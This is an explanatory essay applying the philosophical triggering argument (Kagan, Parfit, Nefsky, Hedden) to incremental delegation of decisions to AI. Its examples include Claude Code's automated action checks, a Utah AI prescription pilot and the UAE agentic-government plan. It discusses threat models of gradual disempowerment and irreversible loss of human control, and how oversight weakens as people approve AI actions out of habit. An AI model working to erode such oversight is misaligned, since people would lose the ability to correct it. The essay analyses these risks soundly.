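# Does each step of delegation to AI carry catastrophe risk? The triggering argument and its critics

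## Handing decisions to AI one step at a time

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that a person would otherwise have handled. It rarely happens all at once. A programmer might stop approving each command that a coding tool runs, or a ministry might move its services to software one at a time. Some researchers fear that many such transfers could leave people unable to take the decisions back, but even someone who shares this fear may struggle to identify which transfer does the damage. Moral philosophers have discussed the same puzzle in voting, shopping and pollution, where they ask whether a series of acts can end in disaster when no single act does any harm. One reply, which the philosopher Shelly Kagan made well known, is the triggering argument. According to this argument, if catastrophe occurs somewhere in the series, each step has some chance of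 causing it and therefore carries an expected harm.

### What counts as a step

A *delegation step* is one further decision or task that people hand to an AI system. Steps come in very different sizes.

One small step in handing decisions to AI involved Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software. The program used to ask users for permission before it acted. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers, so an automated check now reviews each action, usually without notifying the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97 percent of the requests anyway. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to use the program and showed each of them one plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 percent of the time, while the automated check stopped 89 percent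 of the same commands. These figures come from the company that sells the product, but if they are roughly right, the change made users safer.

The company Garner Health used a central setting to switch the same mode on for all 550 of its employees. Under the definition, this could count as one step or 550. Either count works as long as whoever does the arithmetic uses the same unit throughout.

Utah has begun to hand one kind of decision, the renewal of prescriptions, to AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lets a chatbot called Doctronic process renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed, except controlled substances. In the first of three phases, the chatbot assesses requests, but a licensed practitioner must still authorise each one. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent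 of the system's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Removing the practitioner's authorisation would be a second step, and it would look small after months in which physicians had agreed with most of the system's recommendations. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that the programme amounts to "giving something that is not human a medical license", though he does not oppose AI prescribing as such.

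In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates government announced that within two years it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes a phased rollout in which the government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt the change. Officials will reach the target service by service. The Cabinet has approved a first list of services to transfer, grouped under citizens, residents, businesses and the general public (Dubai Media Office, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*). The first four government agents include one for procurement and one for tax auditing, according to the Dubai Media Office. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reported that the plan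 had 17 outside partners by late November 2026.

### The worry about the whole, and the case for each part

The loss of human influence over society through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI is usually called gradual disempowerment, after *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). They argue that it would happen because economies, cultures and states would no longer need human participation to function, and that it requires neither a sudden jump in what AI can do nor a machine that plots to seize power. They also argue that the loss could become "effectively irreversible", which they class as an existential catastrophe, a permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises a related category from the International AI Safety Report, "passive" loss of control,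 in which people delegate important decisions because of competition or trust until those decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms in two gradual scenarios, including the one described by Kulveit and colleagues.

Someone can accept all of this and still defend every step with the *no-difference claim*, which is that no single delegation step does harm, even if all of them together do. For example, an official might have to decide whether to hand parking appeals to an AI system in an agency that has already handed over 600 other kinds of decision. The official reasons that if the agency could still take back those 600, it could surely take back 601, and if it could not, the harm has already happened. Handing over parking appeals would therefore make no difference in either case.

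Budget accounting also favors delegation. An official who hands parking appeals to AI can count the hours saved and how much faster appeals are decided. Any loss would come from all such transfers combined, and the budget for parking appeals doesn't record a share of it.

Habit also contributes to gradual delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a study of how people and AI systems hand tasks to one another, describes a "zone of indifference" within which people accept decisions without further scrutiny. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, newcomers to Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. This familiarity explains why the next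 step feels insignificant, but it is not evidence that the step is insignificant.

The no-difference claim is often made alongside a separate argument about competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist the pressure to replace people will lose their place to those who do not. A firm might conclude that refusing to take a step is pointless because a competitor will take it instead. That is a reason to doubt that refusing prevents the step, whereas the no-difference claim is about whether the step makes anything worse once somebody takes it. An agency with no competitors could still make that claim.

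### Three meanings of "harmful"

Much of the quarrel over the no-difference claim depends on what a speaker means by harm.

A step is harmful *in fact* if the outcome is worse with the step than it would have been without it. Suppose a chatbot renews a prescription that any doctor would have refused, and the patient falls ill. Handing over that renewal did harm, however good the odds had looked beforehand, because this meaning doesn't involve probabilities. But people usually find out whether a step was harmful in this sense too late to act on it, and they may never find out if the outcome depends on hundreds of other steps.

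A step has *expected harm* if, given what the decision-maker knows beforehand, it has some chance of making the outcome worse. A driver who runs a red light harms no one if the crossing turns out to be empty, but the driver still took a risk with other people's lives, and expected harm measures that risk.

A step is *wrong to take* if the decision-maker ought not to take it. Expected harm alone does not determine whether a step is wrong. Driving a child to the beach carries a small chance of a crash, but hardly anyone thinks the trip is wrong, because the day out is worth the risk. An official who secretly let a chatbot sign prescriptions in a doctor's name would deceive the patients, and that seems wrong even if every patient did just as well.

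The no-difference claim is most naturally read as a claim about actual harm. People who invoke it usually want to conclude that because this step does no harm, it is not wrong for the agency to take it. That inference leaves out expected harm. A defender of the triggering argument can grant that nearly every step will turn out to be harmless and still hold that each one carried an expected harm when the agency took it.

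### Expected value

Decision theorists use *expected value* to compare a likely gain with an unlikely loss. They multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products.

Take an office that can let an AI system check its invoices. The change saves 50 euros a day for certain. On any given day there is also a 5 percent chance that the system will pass a fraudulent invoice which a clerk would have caught, at a cost of 600 euros. The expected harm is 0.05 × 600 = 30 euros a day, and the expected value of the change is

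50 − (0.05 × 600) = +20 euros a day.

The 20 euros is a daily average. The office gains 50 euros on nineteen days out of twenty and loses 550 on the remaining one, so over a thousand days it should end up roughly 20,000 euros ahead. If the fraud cost 2,000 euros instead, the expected harm would rise to 100 euros and the expected value would fall to −50, so the office should keep its clerk. Nineteen days out of twenty would still look as good as before, so the manager can learn little from a run of good days alone about which of the two situations the office is in.

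Unlike expected value, expected harm counts only the losses, so a step can have an expected harm and still be well worth taking, as the invoice system was at first.

The office can observe its average result because it repeats the gamble daily, but nobody can do this with a catastrophe that happens once and cannot be undone. For such a catastrophe, a probability expresses how confident the decision-maker is that it will happen, and expected value is a rule for weighing that confidence against the stakes. Philosophers disagree about how far to trust the rule when the chances are tiny and the losses enormous.

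### An agency with a thousand kinds of decision

In an invented example, a public agency makes 1,000 kinds of decision, from parking appeals to building permits, and hands them to AI one kind at a time. Each handover counts as one delegation step and gains the agency 10 units of value, after subtracting losses from ordinary mistakes such as a badly judged appeal. The units could be money, hours, or anything else that measures gains and losses on one scale.

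In this example, "catastrophe" means only that nobody can take the decisions back. Perhaps the staff who knew how to make them have left, and the services would collapse if anyone switched the systems off. The definition follows a point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026). It argues that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way to reverse it. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, feared the same thing on a larger scale, with people depending so critically on AI agents that they could not "just turn it off" to find out what had gone wrong.

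The catastrophe costs 100,000 units. The agency puts the chance that the full handover contains it at 20 percent.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Delegation steps | 1,000 |
| Gain from each step | 10 units |
| Gain from the full handover | 10,000 units |
| Cost of the catastrophe | 100,000 units |
| Chance that the full handover contains the catastrophe | 20 percent |
| Expected harm of the full handover | 20,000 units |

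All of the inputs are invented, with round figures to keep the arithmetic easy. No real agency has produced such an estimate. The example also simplifies reality. The agency has no competitors, so it cannot argue that someone else would take the step anyway. The catastrophe either happens or does not, whereas a real agency might lose control gradually. The 100,000 units measure only this agency's loss. The disempowerment of humanity would be a far greater loss, and researchers dispute its probability.

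The 20 percent describes the agency's uncertainty about its own situation. Its managers do not know whether they could still reclaim their decisions after 1,000 transfers, and they think it four times as likely that they could as that they could not. On those numbers the expected value of handing over everything is

10,000 − (0.20 × 100,000) = −10,000 units.

By expected value, then, the agency should not make the full handover, even though it would most probably finish 10,000 units better off. This verdict depends heavily on the managers' estimate of the chance of catastrophe. At 10 percent the full handover would break even, and at 5 percent it would have an expected gain of 5,000 units.

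However, the agency never faces that choice. An official instead considers a proposal to transfer parking appeals, with a gain of 10 units. The 20 percent figure applies to the handover as a whole, and nobody can tell from the table how much of it comes from parking appeals. An official who holds the no-difference claim will put the harm of this step at zero, and do the same for each of the other 999 steps, while accepting an expected harm of 20,000 units for all 1,000 together.

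## The argument that any step might be the one that matters

If every step contributes zero, the official has to explain where the 20,000 units of expected harm come from. Defenders of the triggering argument think the zeros are wrong because the official has treated an unlikely harm as an impossible one. Philosophers developed the argument over about forty years, mostly by asking whether it matters if one more person votes or gives up eating chicken. Most of the published objections concern those cases, where the arithmetic is simpler than in delegation.

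### Votes, chickens and very small chances

Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher who judges acts by their effects on the welfare of people and animals, came to the argument after giving up a simpler one. In his book *Animal Liberation* he had assumed that each new vegetarian reduces the demand for meat, and with it the number of animals that farmers breed. Critics replied that one customer among millions is too few to affect production. Singer (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism*, conceded the point. But the industry must respond to a large enough number of vegetarians, he argued, so there must be thresholds, hidden from shoppers by the market, at which one customer fewer means one farm fewer. Suppose that one new vegetarian in every 10,000 tips demand below a threshold and saves 100,000 birds. Someone who becomes a vegetarian without knowing where the threshold lies then saves,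 in expectation,

(1 ÷ 10,000) × 100,000 = 10 birds.

Singer values this exactly as much as saving ten birds for certain. He made up the figures and said he had no idea what the true ones were.

Other philosophers at the time held that utilitarians should ignore very tiny chances altogether. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, a two-page letter to a philosophy journal, answered them with the example of a US presidential election. Derek Parfit took an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result. If the better candidate would bring an average benefit of *b* to each of 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of the vote is

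(200 million × *b*) ÷ 100 million = 2*b*,

so voting is worthwhile as long as *b* is more than half of what the vote costs the voter and others.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined nuclear reactors in which every component has a one-in-a-million chance, each day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. Engineers who ignored all chances that small would ignore every component. With many reactors and many components, it would take only a few days to run the risk a million times, and a catastrophe would follow fairly soon. Parfit concluded that people can usually neglect a very small chance, but not when it affects a great many people or when they take it a great many times. Delegation to AI could meet both conditions. Chappell (2021), in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm*, calls the mistake of ignoring such chances "rounding to zero".

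Norcross (2004), in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, supposed that 250 million Americans eat 25 chickens a year each, and that the industry cuts production only when another 10,000 of them stop eating chicken. Each group of 10,000 would spare 250,000 chickens a year, so one person with a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the cut would spare an expected 25 chickens a year, as many as that person used to eat. The two numbers match because Norcross assumes that the more people it takes to trigger a cut, the larger the cut. He compared the risk with flying a plane for a week with broken emergency exits. The chance that anyone will need the exits that week is far below 1 in 10,000, yet people would be outraged to learn that an airline had knowingly taken that risk.

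A small probability can also be a careless guess. In *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection* (2020), Norcross recalls a physicist who tried to reassure a television interviewer about the particle collider at CERN. The physicist said the chance that it would destroy the Earth was no more than about one in ten million. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing seven billion people amounts to 700 expected deaths. Norcross adds that, according to people who claim to know the subject, the figure was wildly wrong and there is no reason to give the danger any positive probability. The same problem arises with delegation to AI, where nobody has a well-tested probability of catastrophe to use in such a calculation.

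### Kagan's butcher

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, moved the argument to a supermarket. A butcher pays no attention to individual customers, but he has to restock. Chickens come in crates of 25, so whenever he has sold 25 he orders 25 more, and the farm raises and kills another 25. Kagan imagines a light over the counter that is normally green, turns yellow after 24 sales and flashes red at the 25th, when the order goes out. A customer who saw a green light could buy a chicken knowing that the purchase would change nothing. A customer who saw a yellow light would know that buying one would condemn 25 birds. Real counters have no such light, so a customer knows only that there is a 1 in 25 chance of causing the order:

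(1/25) × 25 chickens = 1 chicken.

In expectation, buying one chicken causes the suffering and death of one chicken, even though 24 out of 25 purchases cause none. If, as Kagan assumes, a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the customer enjoys the meal, the purchase has a negative expected value.

The customer doesn't need to know the size of the crate. If the butcher orders *T* chickens after every *T* sales, each purchase has a 1 in *T* chance of triggering an order of *T* chickens, so the expected harm is still one chicken. Kagan expects orders to match sales because a butcher who ordered too few chickens would run out and one who ordered too many would be left with rotting stock.

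Kagan also gives a general formula. Let *n* people act, let their acts together cause a total harm *B* and a total gain *g*, and suppose that one of the acts triggers the whole harm while each contributes an equal part of the gain. Each person then has a 1/*n* chance of causing *B* and gains *g*/*n* in any case. If *B* is a positive number that measures the size of the harm, the expected value of one act is

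(1/*n*)(*g*/*n* − *B*) + ((*n* − 1)/*n*)(*g*/*n*) = *g*/*n* − *B*/*n*.

The expected harm of an act is *B*/*n* and its gain is *g*/*n*. If the acts do more harm than good in total, each has a negative expected value. Kagan thinks this also holds when several acts each trigger part of the harm, because the harm triggered is then smaller but each act is more likely to trigger it.

Dividing the damage equally among everyone involved also gives *B*/*n*. Kagan rejects that method because belonging to a group that does harm does not show that any one member's act changed anything. In an example he draws from Parfit, five people together save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough. Equal shares would credit each rescuer with five lives, and one of them could cite that credit as a reason for staying when leaving would save somebody else. In the triggering argument, *B*/*n* is instead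 a probability multiplied by a loss, so it is correct only if the probability is about 1/*n*.

### The size of the group, not the place in the queue

Kagan goes on to correct a simplification in the story of the 25th customer. If exactly 25 people buy chickens today, the 25th sets off the order, but all 25 make a difference, because the butcher would have ordered nothing if any one of them had stayed away. If 67 people buy chickens, none of them makes a difference, because the butcher orders two crates and would have ordered two for 66 customers as well. Even the 50th customer, who set off the second order, made no difference, because the next customer would otherwise have done so.

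A purchase therefore makes a difference only if the total number of buyers is a multiple of 25. A customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference, so the expected harm is still one chicken.

The correction has a stranger result for the agency with 1,000 kinds of decision, because the agency can lose its ability to take decisions back only once, whereas the butcher starts counting again after every crate. Suppose the agency would lose this ability at 640 transfers and goes on to make all 1,000. If it had left out any one transfer, including the 640th, it would still have made 999 and lost control. The no-difference claim, as a claim about actual harm, is therefore true of every transfer.

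The official considering parking appeals does not know any of this beforehand. If the agency does have a threshold, and it is equally likely to lie at any number from 1 to 1,000, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it lies at the total the agency finally reaches, in which case leaving out parking appeals would have saved the agency. Kagan's 1/*n* still holds, but it now depends on the official not knowing where the threshold lies relative to the final total. Timing may matter too. Norcross noted that a new vegetarian who does not reach the threshold still shortens the wait until somebody does. A transfer could similarly bring the loss of control forward, although losing control slightly earlier is a much smaller harm than losing it at all.

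In a footnote, Kagan acknowledges that his first analysis fits some cases better. If each person has an independent 1/*n* chance of triggering the harm, the size of the group does not matter, and only the person who triggers the harm makes a difference. Delegation might work like this if, for example, each newly installed system had its own small chance of containing a fault that permanently locked the staff out. For the agency, a chance of about 1 in 4,500 per transfer would produce a 20 percent chance of a lockout over 1,000 transfers. The expected harm of a transfer made while the staff were still in control would then be about 22 units, assuming that no later fault would have locked them out anyway.

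### The argument for delegation

Searches turned up no published statement of the triggering argument for AI delegation, so the version below is a reconstruction modelled on Kagan's. The nearest published discussion is by Sienicki and Sienicki, who describe "accumulated delegation", in which each transfer may be reasonable but the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course. They describe the puzzle but do not give the reply about expected harm.

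1. The full sequence of delegation steps ends in catastrophe, or may do so.
2. If it does, some step in the sequence makes the outcome worse than it would have been with one step fewer.
3. Nobody knows beforehand which step that is.
4. So each step has some chance of being that step.
5. That chance, multiplied by the loss, is greater than the gain from the step.

It follows that each step has an expected harm greater than its gain.

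The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. Not knowing which step matters may show that each step has some chance of mattering, but not how large that chance is. The butcher's customer could work this out because supply follows demand, so a rarer trigger sets off a proportionately larger order. In delegation, nothing similar ties the size of the loss to the rarity of the trigger. If a catastrophe would lose the agency 100,000 units, the loss is the same whether the threshold is 200 transfers or 900.

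Kagan distinguishes expected harm from wrongness. He writes that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, "condemn" acts with negative expected value, but he avoids calling such acts wrong or forbidden. The argument should also interest people who aren't consequentialists. Nye, Youngman and Williams argue in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (2024) that even people who explain duties in collective cases by fairness or virtue should make the strength of those duties proportional to the expected benefit. Otherwise, they argue, these people cannot explain why somebody should spend an evening organising a union rather than arguing with strangers online.

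### What one step costs the agency

If the agency's catastrophe were certain to lie somewhere in the 1,000 steps, and equally likely to lie at each, Kagan's formula would give an expected harm of

*B*/*n* = 100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100 units a step,

against a gain of 10. At the managers' estimate of 20 percent, the expected harm falls to

0.20 × 100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 20 units a step.

The expected harm is still 20 units, twice the 10 units saved, so the official who proposes to hand over parking appeals should count a net loss of 10.

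| Chance that the full handover contains the catastrophe | Expected harm of one step | Gain from one step | Expected value of one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 100 | 10 | −90 |
| 20 percent | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 percent | 5 | 10 | +5 |

At each probability, evaluating one step gives the same verdict as evaluating the whole handover. At 20 percent, a step loses 10 units in expectation, and a thousand such steps lose 10,000, the same loss the managers would have calculated for the full handover. This holds however finely the agency divides the process. If it split each kind of decision into ten smaller transfers, each transfer would carry a tenth of the expected harm and a tenth of the gain, so the harm would still be twice the gain.

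The agreement does depend on spreading the risk evenly over the steps. A gain of 10 units balances a loss of 100,000 when the chance of triggering the loss is 1 in 10,000. If a 20 percent chance of catastrophe is spread evenly, each step has a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering it, which is twice that. An official with good reason to think that parking appeals carry less than half the average risk could accept every figure in the table and still recommend the transfer.

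### Which premises the critics attack

Kulveit and colleagues support the claim that the sequence may end in catastrophe. They think that gradual disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?* disputes this first premise and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that the gradual scenarios share. Sienicki and Sienicki's distinction between delegation and permanent disempowerment is another reason for doubt. A critic of the premise doesn't have to show that catastrophe is impossible. In the agency's case, showing that the chance is below 10 percent would be enough.

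A simple argument supports the second premise, that some step must make the outcome worse. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes an early version from 1971 by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, about people who cheat by straining a shared gas supply. Gibbard reasoned that the total effect of all the cheats is the effect of the first, plus what the second adds, and so on to the last. If the total is calamitous, at least one of these additions must be bad, just as a thousand zeros cannot add up to a loss of 100,000 units. Kagan goes further and offers a proof that there must be a threshold whenever the harm consists in how people feel.

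Julia Nefsky, the best-known opponent of this premise, adapts a case of Parfit's in which 10,000 people each add a pint of water to a cart for 10,000 thirsty men. Each pint gives each man about one extra drop. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, explains her view that any thresholds here are so vague that one more pint never makes the difference. Brian Hedden instead objects that two outcomes may not be equally good even though neither is better, in which case the differences cannot simply be added up. Some writing on AI assumes a threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control as disruptions that weaken society until "a critical event triggers a catastrophe". This is compatible with the second premise, but the paper describes how the loss might happen without giving a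 reason why it must happen that way.

Kagan himself gives an exception to the third premise, that nobody knows which step matters. In his example, a customer has proof that the butcher reorders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. The customer would be the 67th buyer, so the purchase has zero expected harm and Kagan doesn't object to it. Norcross grants a similar case about the last chicken sandwich in a restaurant that is seconds from closing, but he doubts that anyone can ever be certain. An agency might come closer to certainty than a shopper can, for example if it regularly practised taking decisions back from AI and had plenty of spare trained staff.

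Venkatesh himself objects to the fourth premise, that each step has a chance of making the difference. He uses a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams about George, a chemist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. If George refuses, another scientist will take the job and do equivalent research. The work affects the outcome, but George's acceptance does not, because someone will do the work anyway. A firm might be in George's position if its competitors would immediately hand over the same decisions to AI.

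Budolfson accepts that a step may have some chance of triggering the harm, but he denies that ignorance of which step matters is enough alone to justify putting that chance at 1/*n*. He therefore objects to the fifth premise. People often know that a system has buffers, which can make the chance far smaller than 1/*n*.

One more act can add far less risk than the average act, as a dispute about AI developers shows. The essay *Marginal risk is BS* criticises companies that count only the risk they add to what others are already doing, which its author calls "baby steps towards catastrophe". The author first reasoned that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's added risk should be about a third to a tenth of the total. A reader replied with an example in which three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, any such AI has a 10 percent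 chance of being safe, and the first one built decides the outcome. The chance of disaster is 89.28 percent with three developers and 86.4 percent with two, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points, while a third of the total would be almost 30. The author agreed that the first calculation was too simple, and added a footnote saying that it overestimates the added risk when the developers' risks overlap or have a common cause.

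## Whether a gradual loss of control must contain a threshold

Gibbard's reasoning about the cheats works well for harms that people can count. Applying it to delegation requires assuming that each transfer has an effect of some definite size, possibly zero, and that these effects add up to the whole. Loss of control doesn't obviously work like this. An agency that has handed over nothing is plainly in charge of its decisions, and after 1,000 transfers it may plainly not be. Yet it sounds absurd to say that the agency was in charge until it handed over one particular task, such as parking appeals, and then lost control.

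Kagan separates two kinds of collective harm. In a *triggering case*, at least one act makes a difference that matters morally. In an *imperceptible difference case*, no single act does, though enough of them together do great harm. The triggering argument multiplies an act's chance of doing harm by the size of the harm, so it fails in an imperceptible difference case, where that chance is zero. Kagan accepts that the expected value of such an act would be zero at worst, and positive if the act brought any gain. If delegation were like this, the official who puts the harm of each of the 1,000 transfers at zero would have made no mistake about small probabilities.

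### A thousand switches

The best-known candidate for an imperceptible difference case is Parfit's story of the harmless torturers, which Kagan simplifies. A machine gives electric shocks to a single victim, and each of 1,000 people controls one of its switches. The victim feels no pain when every switch is off and is in agony when all 1,000 are on, though the current does no permanent damage. Each switch adds so little current that the victim cannot tell whether it is on or off. If 1,000 switches seem too few for this, the example can use a million.

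Suppose 778 people have flipped their switches. The victim is in considerable pain but could not tell the difference if only 777 switches were on, so each of the 778 people can apparently say truthfully that their switch made no difference.

Parfit thought that each torturer harms the victim, but imperceptibly. Kagan finds this hard to believe about pain. The extra current may make the victim's neurons fire faster, but pain is bad because of how it feels, and he doubts it makes sense to speak of pain increasing without feeling worse. He therefore argues that the case, as described, is impossible.

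His proof assumes that no two neighbouring settings of the machine feel different and derives a contradiction:

1. With no switches on, the victim answers "no" to the question "Are you in pain?"
2. If neighbouring settings never feel different, the victim must give the same answer at each setting as at the one before.
3. So the victim answers "no" with one switch on, with two, and so on up to 1,000.
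4. But with 1,000 switches on, the victim is in agony and answers "yes".

At least one setting must therefore feel different from the one before it, so somebody's switch does make a difference. Kagan regards this as a conceptual truth that needs no experimental support.

The change could be small. The victim might report mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred at one setting and eleven times at the next. Kagan also allows that two neighbouring settings, such as 66 and 67, might seem identical when the victim compares them directly. The victim might still detect a difference by comparing each with having the machine off, if 66 feels the same as off and 67 does not. Philosophers call this indirect comparison *triangulation*.

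A single answer from somebody in pain is not very reliable, so an argument that Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy published in 1997 uses repeated answers. As Hedden describes it in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, they give the victim unlimited time with the machine. The victim can return to each setting as often as necessary, even infinitely often, and each time writes down the best available description of how painful it was, in any words. Together, the notes show what the victim is disposed to say at each setting, with random variation between occasions averaged out. Since the notes for setting 0 differ from the notes for setting 1,000, the notes for some pair of neighbouring settings must differ too, if only slightly. Arntzenius and McCarthy conclude that those two settings do not feel the same.

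### Nefsky's reply

Nefsky answered Kagan in the same journal in 2011. Her most general objection is that his proof has the form of an old puzzle, the *sorites paradox*, named after the Greek word for a heap. The paradox arises from vague terms such as "bald", "tall" and "heap", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes as having blurred boundaries. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. So two grains do not make a heap, nor do three, and repeating this step "proves" that a million grains do not.

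Almost everybody agrees that something in this reasoning is wrong, but philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what. Nefsky says Kagan gives "a sorites argument as though it were a simple reductio proof", a proof that refutes an assumption by deriving a contradiction from it. If that were enough, the same method would show that there is one particular hair whose removal makes a man bald. *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr 2021), the source of this quotation, lists other responses to the paradox, including three that don't require accepting Kagan's threshold. Peter Unger accepted the conclusion and held that there are no heaps, Bertrand Russell thought that arguments containing vague words are neither valid nor invalid, and Michael Dummett concluded that vague predicates are incoherent.

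Kagan had noticed the resemblance and wrote in a footnote that his argument does not resolve the sorites paradox. Perhaps no single grain turns a non-heap into a heap, he argued, but some grains must make a visible difference, because a million grains look different from one. This defence is weak because the proof also relies on a vague term. It infers the differences that people can see or feel from the victim's answers to "Are you in pain?", so the victim must decide at every setting whether "in pain" applies.

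Nefsky also argues that reports can change when feelings do not. Gunnemyr points out that a victim who may answer only "yes" or "no" has to switch somewhere, even if nothing in the experience distinguishes that point. Hedden adds that a victim's words may respond to things the victim doesn't feel, such as the condition of the tissue. Arntzenius and McCarthy's patient record-keeping doesn't solve this problem, because it would record such influences just as reliably as the pain. Kagan replies that the reports are immediate and spontaneous descriptions of the experience. Hedden doubts that people can keep other influences out of their reports, and observes that if Kagan simply stipulates that they do, he no longer needs the reports.

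Nefsky adds that even if some setting does feel different from the one before, it need not feel worse. Hedden compares this with two paintings that look different but are equally beautiful. The triggering argument needs a step that makes the outcome worse, not just different.

Nefsky's example about water does not involve feelings. Two poor communities have an equal claim to a large supply of clean water, and an international committee has to divide it. A fair division gives each community about half, but Nefsky says fairness is not precise enough to require exactly half, so a few more drops on one side do not make the division less fair in a sense that matters. Yet if the committee kept moving drops across one at a time, one community would eventually have nearly all the water. Kagan's proof does not apply here, because there is no victim whose answers could change. The case also looks more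 like delegation than the torture machine does, because people do not feel their share of control over society the way they feel a shock, and it may seem that they need only roughly enough of it.

Some philosophers consider the dispute settled in Nefsky's favour. *What Is the Point of Helping?* calls Kagan's approach "untenable" for Nefsky's reasons. Gunnemyr draws the more modest conclusion, which seems right, that Nefsky shows Kagan's proof fails but does not show that its conclusion is false.

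### A shorter argument for a threshold

Hedden concedes that the earlier proofs were flawed and offers a new one that doesn't rely on reports. It depends on transitivity. A relation is *transitive* if, whenever it holds between *a* and *b* and between *b* and *c*, it also holds between *a* and *c*. For example, if Anna is exactly as tall as Ben, and Ben is exactly as tall as Carla, then Anna is exactly as tall as Carla. Hedden claims that every relation of the form "exactly as … as" is transitive.

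If each setting of the machine were exactly as painful as the one before, setting 1,000 would be exactly as painful as setting 0. It is not, so at least one setting must differ in painfulness from the one before it.

"Cannot tell apart from" is a different relation, and it is not transitive. A victim might be unable to tell any setting from the next but easily tell the first from the last. Hedden thinks the torture case seems possible because people assume that two settings are exactly as painful as each other if the victim cannot tell them apart. People rarely make that mistake about temperature, since they know that one cup of tea may be slightly hotter than another even when a thermometer gives the same reading for both.

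This argument does not dismiss the sorites paradox, as Nefsky accused Kagan of doing. The usual paradox relies on the premise that if one setting is not painful, the next is not painful either. Hedden agrees that this premise is compelling and offers no solution to the paradox. But a defender of the harmless torturers needs a different premise, that each setting is *exactly* as painful as the last, which is much less compelling to anyone who distinguishes "exactly" from "almost exactly". A switch can add a little pain without being the one that takes the victim from "not in pain" to "in pain".

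A critic could accept all this and reply that differences too small for anyone to detect do not matter morally. In response, Hedden imagines a creature that feels many levels of pain but introspects so poorly that it can tell two pains apart only when one is very slight and the other intense. On the critic's view, it would not matter whether this creature suffered slight or moderate pain, which is hard to accept. If some differences matter even though the sufferer cannot detect them, then flipping one more of a torturer's switches may harm the victim even if the victim cannot detect the change.

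Zach Barnett defends the same conclusion with a story that Gunnemyr retells. Ten thousand agonisingly thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one on each of its 10,000 steps. Each step has a canteen, which holds one drop of water on the first step, two on the second, and so on up to 10,000 at the top. Before anyone drinks, the traveller on the bottom step suggests moving to the top while all the others move down one step. Each of the other 9,999 would lose a single drop. If one drop can never affect anybody's suffering, the move would greatly relieve one person's thirst without making anyone else suffer more. But the travellers could then repeat the move 10,000 times, improving matters every time, and end up where they started. Since that is absurd, single drops must matter, whether or not a drinker can notice them. Erik Carlson and two colleagues have found a gap in this reasoning, since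 a group's total suffering might grow even though no member suffers more. Gunnemyr replies that even then, the water lost by the group would matter.

The argument from transitivity also applies to the two communities dividing water. An even division is fairer than one that gives a single community everything, so the divisions between those two cannot all be exactly as fair as each other. Nefsky would presumably answer that fairness is too imprecise for "exactly" to apply. Hedden's own objection also still applies, since two outcomes can be at parity, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. He does not think this objection affects the torture machine, where only the intensity of the pain varies.

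### Vague words and the facts underneath

Nefsky's examples persuade partly because their key words are vague. Chappell (2013), in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, argues that the harm lies in the facts, and that only the words describing them are vague. In one of Nefsky's cases, a village's anglers each take one fish too many from a lake. She suggests that there may be no sharp boundary between a fish population with a healthy ability to replenish itself and one without it. Chappell agrees that "healthy" has no sharp boundary but asks how the population itself could be vague, since no fish has an indeterminate number of offspring. As the anglers take more fish, the population's prospects get worse by small amounts, and these matter rather than the point at which people stop using the word "healthy". *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* lists the confusion of vague words with the facts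 they describe as the "verbal vagueness fallacy".

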